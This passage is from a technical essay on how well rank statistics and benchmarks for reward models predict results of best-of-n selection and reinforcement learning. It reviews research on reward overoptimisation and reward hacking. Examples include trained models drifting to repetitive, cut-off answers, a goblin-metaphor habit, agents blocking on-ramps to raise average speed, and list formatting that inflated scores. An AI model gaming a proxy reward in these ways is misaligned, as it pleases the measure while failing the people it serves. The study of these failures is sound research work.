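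The groups can also share their labels. A rating at proxy percentile u counts towards V(n) with weight

n u^(n-1) / [(1 + 4u³ + 16u¹⁵ + 64u⁶³) / 4].

The denominator is how much more often this plan samples percentile u than random sampling would, so dividing by it corrects for the extra labels near the top. The same 1,000 ratings then give an estimate for n = 32, which nobody tested directly. No rating gets a weight above about 2.1. The raters should not know how an output was chosen.

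Even with good sampling, a small decline takes many labels to detect. If the win rate against random outputs falls from 68% at n = 16 to 64% at n = 64, a developer would need about 2,200 comparisons at each n, or 4,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the 5% significance level. If raters instead compared the best-of-16 pick with the best-of-64 pick, the developer would need only about 1,000 comparisons, because each one would measure the difference directly.

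Generating the outputs also takes a lot of compute. Sampling afresh for each pick requires 64 new answers for every best-of-64 pick and another 16 for every best-of-16 pick. *WebGPT* instead reuses one pool of m outputs for every n up to m. It applies the earlier pool formula for proxy A, which weights each output by its chance of having the highest proxy score among n outputs drawn at random from the pool. This estimator is unbiased: averaged over repeated pools, it equals V(n).

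With a pool of 128 and n = 64, the top output has a weight of 0.50, the next 0.25 and the third about 0.13. The top ten supply more than 99.9% of the winners, so people don't need to rate the rest. At n = 16 the top ten supply only 75%, so rating them alone is not enough. To avoid rating long lists, a developer can sample one output per prompt, using these weights as probabilities, and have a person rate only that output. The average rating over prompts is still an unbiased estimate of V(n).

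*WebGPT* reports that the estimator, applied to scores from a second reward model trained on separate data, predicted human preference well up to n = 64. The team expected it to be too optimistic at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models share. Human ratings avoid that problem, but a small pool is no more informative when humans rate it. As n approaches m, the estimate depends on fewer outputs, and at n = m it uses only one per prompt. Only adding prompts then improves precision, so labeling one output for each of 250 prompts is usually more informative than labeling ten for each of 25.

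## Reinforcement learning and outputs that were not in the sample

Even if a developer carefully samples and labels the top of a proxy's ranking, the labels describe only outputs from the model before training. Those labels are enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, because outputs that were almost absent when the developer measured rho can become common during training. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, which rho doesn't measure because it depends only on their order.

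### Training uses the size of the scores

The usual training objective, average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, has an exact solution. The ideal trained model writes output y with probability

(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the proxy reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. Each extra β of proxy reward multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

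Suppose a model writes three outputs equally often, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 1. After ideal training their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. If the third output scores 8 instead of 3, its probability becomes 99.7%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so rho and best-of-n don't change. But if the third output is really the worst, training does much more harm in the second case.

Reward models trained on human comparisons can easily produce such gaps. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that people prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between the two, yet with β = 1 the raw scores favour the second by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues replace each score with the logarithm of the probability that a person prefers the output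 to the reference, which cuts the factor to 1.01. For helpfulness, they set the reference at about the 85th percentile of the original model's scores for the same prompt, so improvements above that level count for little.

The conversion leaves every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but it changed the trained models. At each level of KL divergence, models trained on the converted scores beat the original model more often than models trained on the raw scores did. This held whether the evaluator was a larger reward model or an AI judge. Training on raw scores also produced more answers formatted as lists and more advice to consult a professional, both of which raised the score without making answers better.

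A developer can remove the dependence on score size by converting proxy scores to percentiles, which *InfAlign* (2024) calls reward calibration, and training on those. Rank statistics then describe all the score information that training uses, at least for the original model's outputs.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Small gaps between scores can also slow training, even if the reward model ranks the outputs perfectly. Many training methods compare each output's reward with the average for other outputs to the same prompt, so if the rewards are nearly equal, each update changes the model very little.

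*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to v^(-1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward among the original model's outputs for a prompt. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The paper also proves, for a simplified model with a separate parameter for each output, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that misorders almost every pair of outputs, as long as the inaccurate one scores a single good output much higher than everything else.

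The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a public reward model as the gold reward. One proxy kept the gold reward's ranking but compressed the differences between outputs. The others were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of data. All rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance on the original model's outputs | Pairwise accuracy on those outputs |
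|---|---|---|
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Proxy trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Proxy trained on the original model's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the correlation between a reward's variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83, compared with -0.28 for pairwise accuracy. These correlations come from only six proxies, one of which was designed to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly, so the negative sign is weak evidence about reward models in general.

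With best-of-n, the compressed reward would always have picked the best output in the sample. Its weakness in training is also unrelated to overoptimisation, since true quality rises slowly instead of falling. Accuracy matters more in longer runs. Razin and colleagues found that the gold reward levels off sooner when training uses a proxy, and may then decline. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

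### The same rho with errors at the top or the bottom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use the exponential weighting to work out where scoring errors matter most. They measure true quality in percentiles and assume that proxy rewards are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. An output's proxy reward is then its proxy percentile u, and the trained model's expected true percentile, which is also its win rate against the original model, is

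∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) - 1)].

This is the best-of-n identity with exponential weights instead of n u^(n-1). The version of soft best-of-n that Gui and colleagues tested uses the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given β, where the errors lie affects the win rate but not the KL divergence. The divergence depends only on the distribution of proxy rewards, which doesn't change when the outputs are reordered.

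They then compare proxies that reverse the order of the best outputs with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. If each proxy reverses a share c of the outputs, the formula implies that reversing the top does e^((1-c)/β) times as much harm as reversing the bottom. The table shows the win rates when c is one half, where both faulty proxies have a rho of 0.75.

| 1/β | KL divergence (nats) | Perfect proxy | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
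|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.632 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.595 | 0.898 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.550 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.520 | 0.980 |

Quality peaks near 0.6 nats and then declines when the best half is reversed, as in claim (b), but it is almost perfect from 1.3 nats on when the worst half is reversed instead. Zhang and colleagues also find that a proxy that ranks only the best tenth correctly soon approaches the optimal win rate, even if it ranks everything else incorrectly.

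The theorem assumes that proxy reward is a function of true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. Real scorers are noisier, but the formula still holds if Q(u) is the average quality at each percentile. The theorem also assumes that rewards are evenly spread, which is more restrictive. This is true of percentiles but generally not of raw scores, where the KL divergence at a given β depends on the score distribution.

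Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. This is correct if "high-reward" refers to the proxy reward, but their examples don't distinguish high proxy reward from high true quality, because the reversed outputs stay within their own half or tenth. The two differ for the earlier proxy that gives its highest scores to the worst hundredth of outputs. The outputs it misjudges most have very low true quality, yet its win rate at 3.6 nats is 0.37, against 0.99 for a perfect proxy.

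### Rubrics that separate good answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better scoring of strong answers improves training. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, and they used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 general prompts.

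A first set of rubrics came from the prompts alone. For the others, GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers from stronger models and added criteria that distinguished the answers in each pair. GPT-4.1 also judged the final results by comparing the trained model's answers on new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model.

| Rubrics | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
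|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four pairs of excellent answers | 38.7% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns give the share of answer pairs that the rubrics ordered the same way as GPT-4.1. Ties count as errors, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing. The narrower range of quality among the strong answers would also lower agreement.

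Win rates and agreement on strong answers rose together, except for a small reversal in the last row. Agreement on weaker answers also rose, though by less, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of errors at the top. The experiment deliberately used GPT-4.1 as both rubric writer and judge so that it could serve as the gold standard, which means the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with people.

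In longer runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the initial rubrics improved early and then declined quickly, in win rate and on separate professional benchmarks. Models trained with the diverse rubrics declined much later.

### Outputs that training makes common

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as frequent as it was, but the exponential formula has no such limit. Suppose one output in a million scores 20β higher than the rest, which all score the same. It would make up 99.8% of the ideal trained model's outputs, but at most 64 in a million of the outputs from best-of-64. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the original model would have had a 0.1% chance of including it, so rho would almost certainly have been calculated without it.

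The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Always writing an output with original probability p incurs a penalty of β × log(1/p), which is 13.8β here and less than the gain of 20β. For heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues proved that an even smaller divergence can be enough. In practice, training may never sample such a rare output. But rewarding one output also makes similar ones more likely, so a habit can gradually become more common until extreme versions appear.

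A related problem is that reward models learn from the original model's outputs. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that when a reward model can't reproduce human judgment exactly, the version that best fits the original outputs is generally not the one that best fits the trained model's outputs. Even unlimited comparisons of original outputs don't fix this. They instead retrain the reward model during the reinforcement learning run, giving more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels. However, their error bound grows with the largest weight, so the correction is least reliable for outputs that were rare in the old data.

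The accuracy of Razin and colleagues' reward models depended on which outputs were tested. The reward model trained entirely on other models' outputs ordered 76.2% of pairs correctly on such outputs but only 58.7% on the original model's. The one trained on the original model's outputs ordered 63.0% correctly on other models' outputs and 66.0% on the original model's. A benchmark built from other models' outputs would therefore have ranked the first reward model higher, although it was less accurate on the kind of outputs it scored during reinforcement learning.

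Measuring rho again during training would help, but a drop would be hard to interpret. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that late in training, a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike and get nearly identical scores. This restriction of range would lower rho even if the reward model were as good as before.

### Repetitive answers and goblins

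*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan et al., 2026) documents a case in which training made high-scoring bad outputs more common. In on-policy distillation, a student model (here Qwen3-1.7B-Base) writes answers and is rewarded according to the probability that a teacher model (here Qwen3-4B) assigns to each token. Before training, the teacher's scores already favoured the student's overlong, repetitive answers, although the teacher rarely wrote such text.

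| On competition mathematics problems | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 4.1% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Answers with severe repetition | 4.2% | 38.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 0.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |

Best-of-8 could have returned a cut-off answer at most 28% of the time. Cui and colleagues don't report rho, but it can be fairly high when a defect is this rare. For example, rho is 0.77 if a proxy ranks the worst 4% of outputs first and the rest in the correct order.

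Accuracy rose, so by that measure true quality did not fall. But leaving answers that hit the length limit out of training raised average accuracy by about three points, so the defect did hold accuracy back. With a different teacher and student, the same method raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful example, ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward for a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers with these words higher than other answers to the same problem. Developers applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the habit grew almost as fast, in relative terms, in responses to other prompts. Even an accurate rho for the Nerdy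 prompts would not have covered those responses.

In robotics, a reward can rank recorded attempts well and still fail when used for training. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, trained simulated agents to push blocks into a goal zone. One learned reward had a tau of 0.61 with the true reward on 400 recorded attempts, but the agent trained on it got no blocks near the goal. Another reward, with a tau of 0.52, worked much better. The first reward rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt, probably because its training treated the final frames of failures and successes as equivalent. Mattson and colleagues note that a strong correlation can hide errors in a small but critical set of situations.

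Training doesn't always expose such errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards (2026)* describes a run in which the reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers written during training against an answer key. Average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below accuracy for all 100 steps, so the model never learned to earn more reward than its accuracy justified. The run was short and the model had only 1.7 billion parameters, but a similar check is possible wherever answer keys exist.

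### What correlation guarantees during training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that accounts for how optimisation changes a model's outputs. A proxy is any reward that correlates positively with true reward on a starting model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy gets lower true reward than the starting model. This test is stricter than the one for overoptimisation, because true reward can fall from its peak and still be higher than the starting model's.

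One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal driving. When the researchers trained the automated cars to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation contained no evidence about it.

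Their main theorem uses r, the ordinary correlation under the starting model. It measures both gains in standard deviations of the starting model's rewards:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward - √((1 - r²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the factors by which training multiplies the original probabilities. The part of the proxy reward that true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 - r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average of that part by at most √((1 - r²) × χ²). Any further gain in proxy reward must come from true reward.

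The same inequality limits the total gain in proxy reward to √χ². A guaranteed improvement therefore requires the model to achieve more than a share √(1 - r²) of that maximum. If proxy rewards are normally distributed and training reaches the ideal exponential weighting, this sets a limit on KL divergence:

| Correlation r | Share of maximum proxy gain required | KL divergence at which the guarantee ends (nats) |
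|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87% | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 44% | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2.83 |

Past the limit, some proxy with the same correlation would bring no improvement. Yet if the errors are also normal and independent of quality, a proxy with r = 0.9 would raise true quality by 4.0 standard deviations at a divergence of 10 nats. OpenAI typically saw quality begin to fall in summarisation at roughly that divergence. As with rho and best-of-n, the same correlation can lead to very different outcomes.

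Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising √χ² instead of KL divergence because it rises much faster when rare outputs become common. If a one-in-a-million output becomes the only output, the KL divergence is 13.8 but √χ² is about 1,000. Developers can then be certain of an improvement when the bound is positive, but they may not be able to make it positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which both rewards could improve but no amount of training makes the bound positive.

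In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength, the score was 16.81 using a KL penalty and 16.94 using a χ² penalty. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best strength also required the true reward, which developers normally don't have.

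## Other statistics, and how well each predicts the result of optimisation

Rho gives a mistake the same weight at the top of a ranking as at the bottom, although selection mostly uses the top. Long before reward models existed, statisticians and search-engine researchers designed rank statistics that give the top more weight. Since 2024, several groups have tested which statistics best predict how well a reward model will work in best-of-n or training.

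### Statistics that give the top more weight

Iman and Conover published the top-down correlation in 1987. It replaces each rank by a Savage score, which for rank i among m items is

S_i = 1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/m.

With ten outputs, the best scores 2.93, the second 1.93, the third 1.43 and the worst 0.10, so the gaps are widest at the top. If an output has Savage score S_A in one ranking and S_B in the other, the coefficient, as WaveMetrics gives it in its software documentation, is

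(Σ S_A S_B - m) / (m - S₁).

Theers's *tdcc*, a function for comparing rankings of variables, can compute the ordinary correlation of the Savage scores, which is the same quantity when there are no ties.

In the earlier example with ten outputs, proxy A reverses the best three and proxy B the worst three, and both have a rho of 0.95. Proxy A swaps the first and third outputs, which lowers the sum by (S₁ - S₃)² = 2.25. Dividing this by m - S₁ = 7.07 shows that the top-down correlation falls by 0.32, from 1 to 0.68. Proxy B swaps the eighth and tenth, so its correlation falls by only (S₈ - S₁₀)²/7.07 = 0.008, to 0.99.

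*A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson) proposed AP correlation for research on search engines, as an alternative to Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For each output in the proxy's ranking, starting from the second, we calculate the share of higher-ranked outputs that really are better than that output. AP correlation is twice the average of these shares, minus one.

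Vigna's weighted tau, from *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), weights each pair of outputs, normally by 1/i + 1/j, where i and j are their ranks. The paper reports that logarithmic weights gave results too close to ordinary tau to add much, and that results with quadratic weights were almost unrelated to it.

Rank-biased overlap, introduced by Webber, Moffat and Zobel, computes the fraction of outputs that two rankings' top-d sets share at each depth d. It then averages these fractions, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p from one depth to the next.

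Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) assigns each output a gain for its true quality and divides that gain by a discount that grows with its position in the proxy's ranking. In the version that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses, the best of m outputs has relevance m and the worst has relevance 1, and

DCG = Σ (2^relevance - 1) / log₂(position + 1).

NDCG is the DCG of the proxy's ranking divided by that of the true ranking.

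The table adds a proxy D, which scores the worst of the ten outputs highest and orders the other nine correctly. Rank-biased overlap uses p = 0.9, and weighted tau is the average of two values, one weighted by each ranking.

| Statistic | A: best three reversed | B: worst three reversed | D: worst output first | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
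| Kendall's tau | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top-down correlation | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0 |
| AP correlation | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| NDCG | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

All five top-weighted statistics separate A from B, which rho and tau cannot do, but they differ on D. If a system scores all ten outputs and returns the one with the highest score, it returns the third best output under A and the worst under D. Yet the NDCG values of A and D differ by only 0.06, because NDCG mostly depends on how far down the ranking the truly best outputs are placed, and D still ranks the best output second.

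AP correlation also depends on which ranking's top is given more weight. If a proxy ranks the worst of 1,000 outputs first and the rest in the correct order, AP correlation is 0.985 when the top of the proxy ranking gets more weight. It is 0.998 when the top of the true ranking does, which is higher than ordinary tau at 0.996, because the misplaced output is last in the true ranking and affects only the final term of the average.

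### Top-down correlation as an average of recoveries

Rho equals the recovery of best-of-2, and top-down correlation has a similar meaning over many values of n. In a large set of outputs, the Savage score at percentile u approaches -log(1 - u), which has the series u + u²/2 + u³/3 + .... Best-of-n weights outputs by n u^(n-1), so each term of the series corresponds to one value of n. If quality is also measured in Savage scores, where a random pick averages 1, the result is

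top-down correlation = Σ (V(n) - 1) / (n(n-1)), summed from n = 2 upwards.

Picking the best of n outputs with a perfect proxy gains 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n over a random pick. Top-down correlation is therefore a weighted average of recovery at every n. Best-of-2 has 25% of the weight, n from 2 to 4 has 48% in total, and n above 64 has only 7%.

This average can hide a failure at a particular n. The earlier proxy that reverses the best tenth of outputs has a top-down correlation of 0.84, and the one that scores the worst hundredth highest has 0.82. At n = 64, the first proxy's picks have an average true percentile of 0.915, compared with 0.520 for the second's. Savage scores differ greatly between the best output in a thousand and the best in ten, so the first proxy's mostly harmless errors lower the correlation nearly as much as the second's serious ones.

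No threshold for the top-down correlation below 1 excludes the worst case, in which the proxy ranks the worst output first. If the other outputs in a pool of 1,000 are in the correct order, the top-down correlation is still 0.97. Like rho, it approaches 1 as the pool grows.

*Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists many more weighted coefficients, including one that correlates scores of the form w^i, with w between 0 and 1. Changing the weights changes which values of n the statistic reflects. A developer who already knows n can avoid choosing weights by estimating V(n) directly.

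### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The fullest comparison of statistics is by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same human and AI preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

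For each pairing, they optimised a language model against the proxy, using either best-of-1,280 or PPO (a common reinforcement learning method) with no KL penalty. They then divided the gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising against the gold reward itself. They used this ratio to estimate "policy regret", although a higher value is better. For best-of-n, the ratio is the same as recovery.

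The researchers computed statistics on five responses per prompt and measured how well each statistic predicted the ratio. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each statistic and the ratio, averaged over 64 resampled test sets. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the gold rank of the proxy's highest-scored response.

| Statistic | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
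| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Recovery of best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| MRR | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

NDCG and MRR, the two statistics that emphasise the top-ranked outputs, predicted the result of optimisation no better than rho. The differences are smaller than the variation between test sets. The rank coefficient Chatterjee's ξ scored highest, at 0.677 and 0.688, but its lead is also smaller than this variation. NDCG varied about twice as much as rho; for best-of-n, its spread was 0.032 and rho's was 0.015.

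This is evidence against switching to NDCG on small test sets, but we can infer little from it about rare errors at the top. About 72% of best-of-1,280 winners come from above the 99.9th percentile of the proxy's ranking. Five random responses to each of the 2,733 prompts would include only about 11 responses in the top 1/1,280 of that ranking, so a failure confined to that region would hardly affect any of the statistics.

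The researchers' method of making proxies also favours statistics that measure overall agreement. They flipped labels at random, which makes a reward model worse in general, so any statistic that detects this general loss will predict the result. To show an advantage for top-weighted statistics, some proxies would need to rank outputs well overall but rank the top outputs badly. In an additional experiment, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for reward models that differed in how much of the training data they had seen than for reward models that differed in their base model.

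The choice of test responses mattered at least as much as the choice of statistic. On the original response pairs of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.753 with best-of-n results and 0.610 with PPO results. On pairs generated by a single model, the correlation with best-of-n results ranged from 0.644 to 0.703. Pairs from the model being optimised gave the lowest of these values but the highest correlation with PPO results, 0.648. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the comparison used ten closely related reward models. A later PPO experiment with the same reward models but no KL penalty found a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

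Wen and colleagues also sorted responses by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middle-ranked and a lower-ranked response were the most predictive of best-of-n results. For PPO, the most predictive pairs contained a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response. They attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively, which pushes outputs into the high-reward range and makes agreement there matter more.

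That fits the general expectation that stronger optimisation depends more on the top outputs. But the researchers sorted outputs by gold reward, whereas optimisation fails when it selects poor outputs with high *proxy* reward. Those outputs would appear in the low or middle group. Middle-against-low pairs may therefore predict best-of-n well because they test whether the proxy gives poor outputs low scores.

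When the total number of responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt usually gave better predictions than using more prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made little difference for PPO.

Accuracy also did not fully predict whether quality would fall, which is claim (b). With one reward model as the gold standard, gold reward hardly fell as n increased. With another, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

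### Rankings of outputs and rankings of models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) appears to show a much clearer failure of rho. The paper introduced PPE, the dataset that Gui and colleagues used for their 65 pairings. Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 human votes comparing the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. The reward models' pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of how people rated the trained models. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had almost no correlation with those ratings.

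However, their rho measures how well a reward model ranks language models, not individual outputs. The test data contain answers from 20 language models, and rho compares the reward model's ranking of those 20 with the human ranking. Mistakes on single answers average out in the ranking, so Athene-RM-70B had a rho of 0.93 although it agreed with voters on only 67% of pairs. The near-zero result is therefore evidence against choosing a reward model by how well it ranks language models, but it is not evidence about rho computed within prompts.

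Translation researchers call these two levels segment-level and system-level evaluation. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that tests of reward models should report the segment level, including whether score sizes are meaningful. The same statistic can be computed at a third level, where the items are reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* uses NDCG, rank-biased overlap, weighted tau and rho to check whether its ranking of reward models matches their results in use. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, uses rho in the same way.

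The training method in PPE gives some information about selection. The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scored response (the best-of-16 pick) became the preferred example, and a response from a random position became the rejected one. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred examples more likely without generating new outputs during training. Even with this selection, ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted the training result best.

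Frick and colleagues also measured best-of-32 accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. It predicted human ratings less well than did pairwise accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones over the whole range. They suggest that best-of-32 results may be more informative for training methods with a greater risk of overoptimisation. Correctness is also a different goal from pleasing voters, so the weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean that best-of-32 accuracy measures the wrong part of the ranking.

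Accuracy correlated more strongly with the human ratings when each reward model's score reflected the kinds of prompt it handled worst, rather than its average across all kinds. The correlation was then 0.80. One proposed explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

With only nine reward models, the correlations have wide margins of error. A correlation of 0.80 over nine points has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and a correlation of zero has one from about -0.66 to 0.66. The ratings ranged only from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of about 10 points, and four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the untrained one. The highest correlations are also probably partly due to luck, because they come from comparing many statistics on many kinds of prompt.

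### Tests that resemble selection

Another approach keeps accuracy as the statistic but makes the test more like best-of-n. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model one better response and at least two worse ones. The model passes only if it scores the better response above all the worse ones. *RMGAP* (2026) uses the same rule.

Reward models scored lower on this test than on ordinary pairs, and their scores were more spread out. Most of the added difficulty on helpfulness comes from the test's pass rule. If a model orders a fraction *a* of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it should pass a list with two worse responses about *a*² of the time.

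| Reward model or judge, on helpfulness | Pairwise accuracy | Its square | Score on the best-of-n test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.838 | 0.70 | 0.705 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.818 | 0.67 | 0.679 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.787 | 0.62 | 0.636 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.774 | 0.60 | 0.604 |

The agreement is less close on harmlessness. Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 66.1% of pairs correctly but passed only 29.9% of the lists, whereas the same calculation gives 44%. The paper notes that AI judges sometimes decline to choose on harmful prompts, which may be one reason.

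To validate the test, Zhou and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of five responses and measured the quality of the picks on other benchmarks. The list test generally predicted these results better than pairwise accuracy did. But if a list score is nearly the square of the pairwise score, the two tests must rank reward models in almost the same order. Any advantage on helpfulness would then come from the few models the two tests rank differently, and the published leaderboard lists only eight reward models of the type used in this check. The test labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on only 75% to 78% of sampled pairs.

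*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger sample of 113 reward models. On most of the benchmark's prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used each model to pick the best of 16 outputs on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

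This shows that accuracy on small sets of responses can predict selection well at moderate n. However, the reward models were deliberately chosen to vary widely in quality, which raises any correlation. The benchmark would probably be less informative for a developer choosing among the ten best. The researchers also tested only up to n = 16, where a defect in the top thousandth of the proxy's ranking would affect fewer than 2% of picks.

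Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good trained models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompt. The best-of-n results of the same reward models still followed their benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues report that other benchmarks had the same weakness, so a better test of ranking alone would probably not remove it.

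One part of *RewardBench 2* measures score size. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the range of scores among the right ones. That range matters in training but makes little difference in best-of-n.

### Sixteen test designs for mathematics

The best evidence for a stricter statistic is from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems with known answers, and compared 16 ways of building a benchmark. For each reward model, they generated 1,024 answers per problem, fitted Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, and computed

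γ = (area between the trusted curve and the proxy's curve) / (area under the trusted curve).

The trusted curve shows the results of selecting outputs with a stronger reward model or by correctness, and the proxy's curve shows the true quality of the outputs selected with the proxy.

Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimisation, but it measures any shortfall from trusted selection. If the proxy's curve is always below the trusted one, γ is 1 minus an average of recovery. Under the normal model, a proxy with a correlation of 0.7 has a γ of 0.3 even though its picks never get worse. A benchmark that predicts γ therefore predicts how much selection will achieve, but may not show whether claim (b) is true.

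Two of the comparisons change only the statistic. One version of the score is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The stricter version counts a problem as passed only if every right answer scores above every wrong one. The table gives r², the share of the variance in γ that each score explains. Correctness is the trusted standard, and the answers come from a mathematics model based on Mistral 7B.

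| Answers per problem | Pairwise score | All-correct score |
|---|---|---|
| One right, nine wrong | 0.854 | 0.936 |
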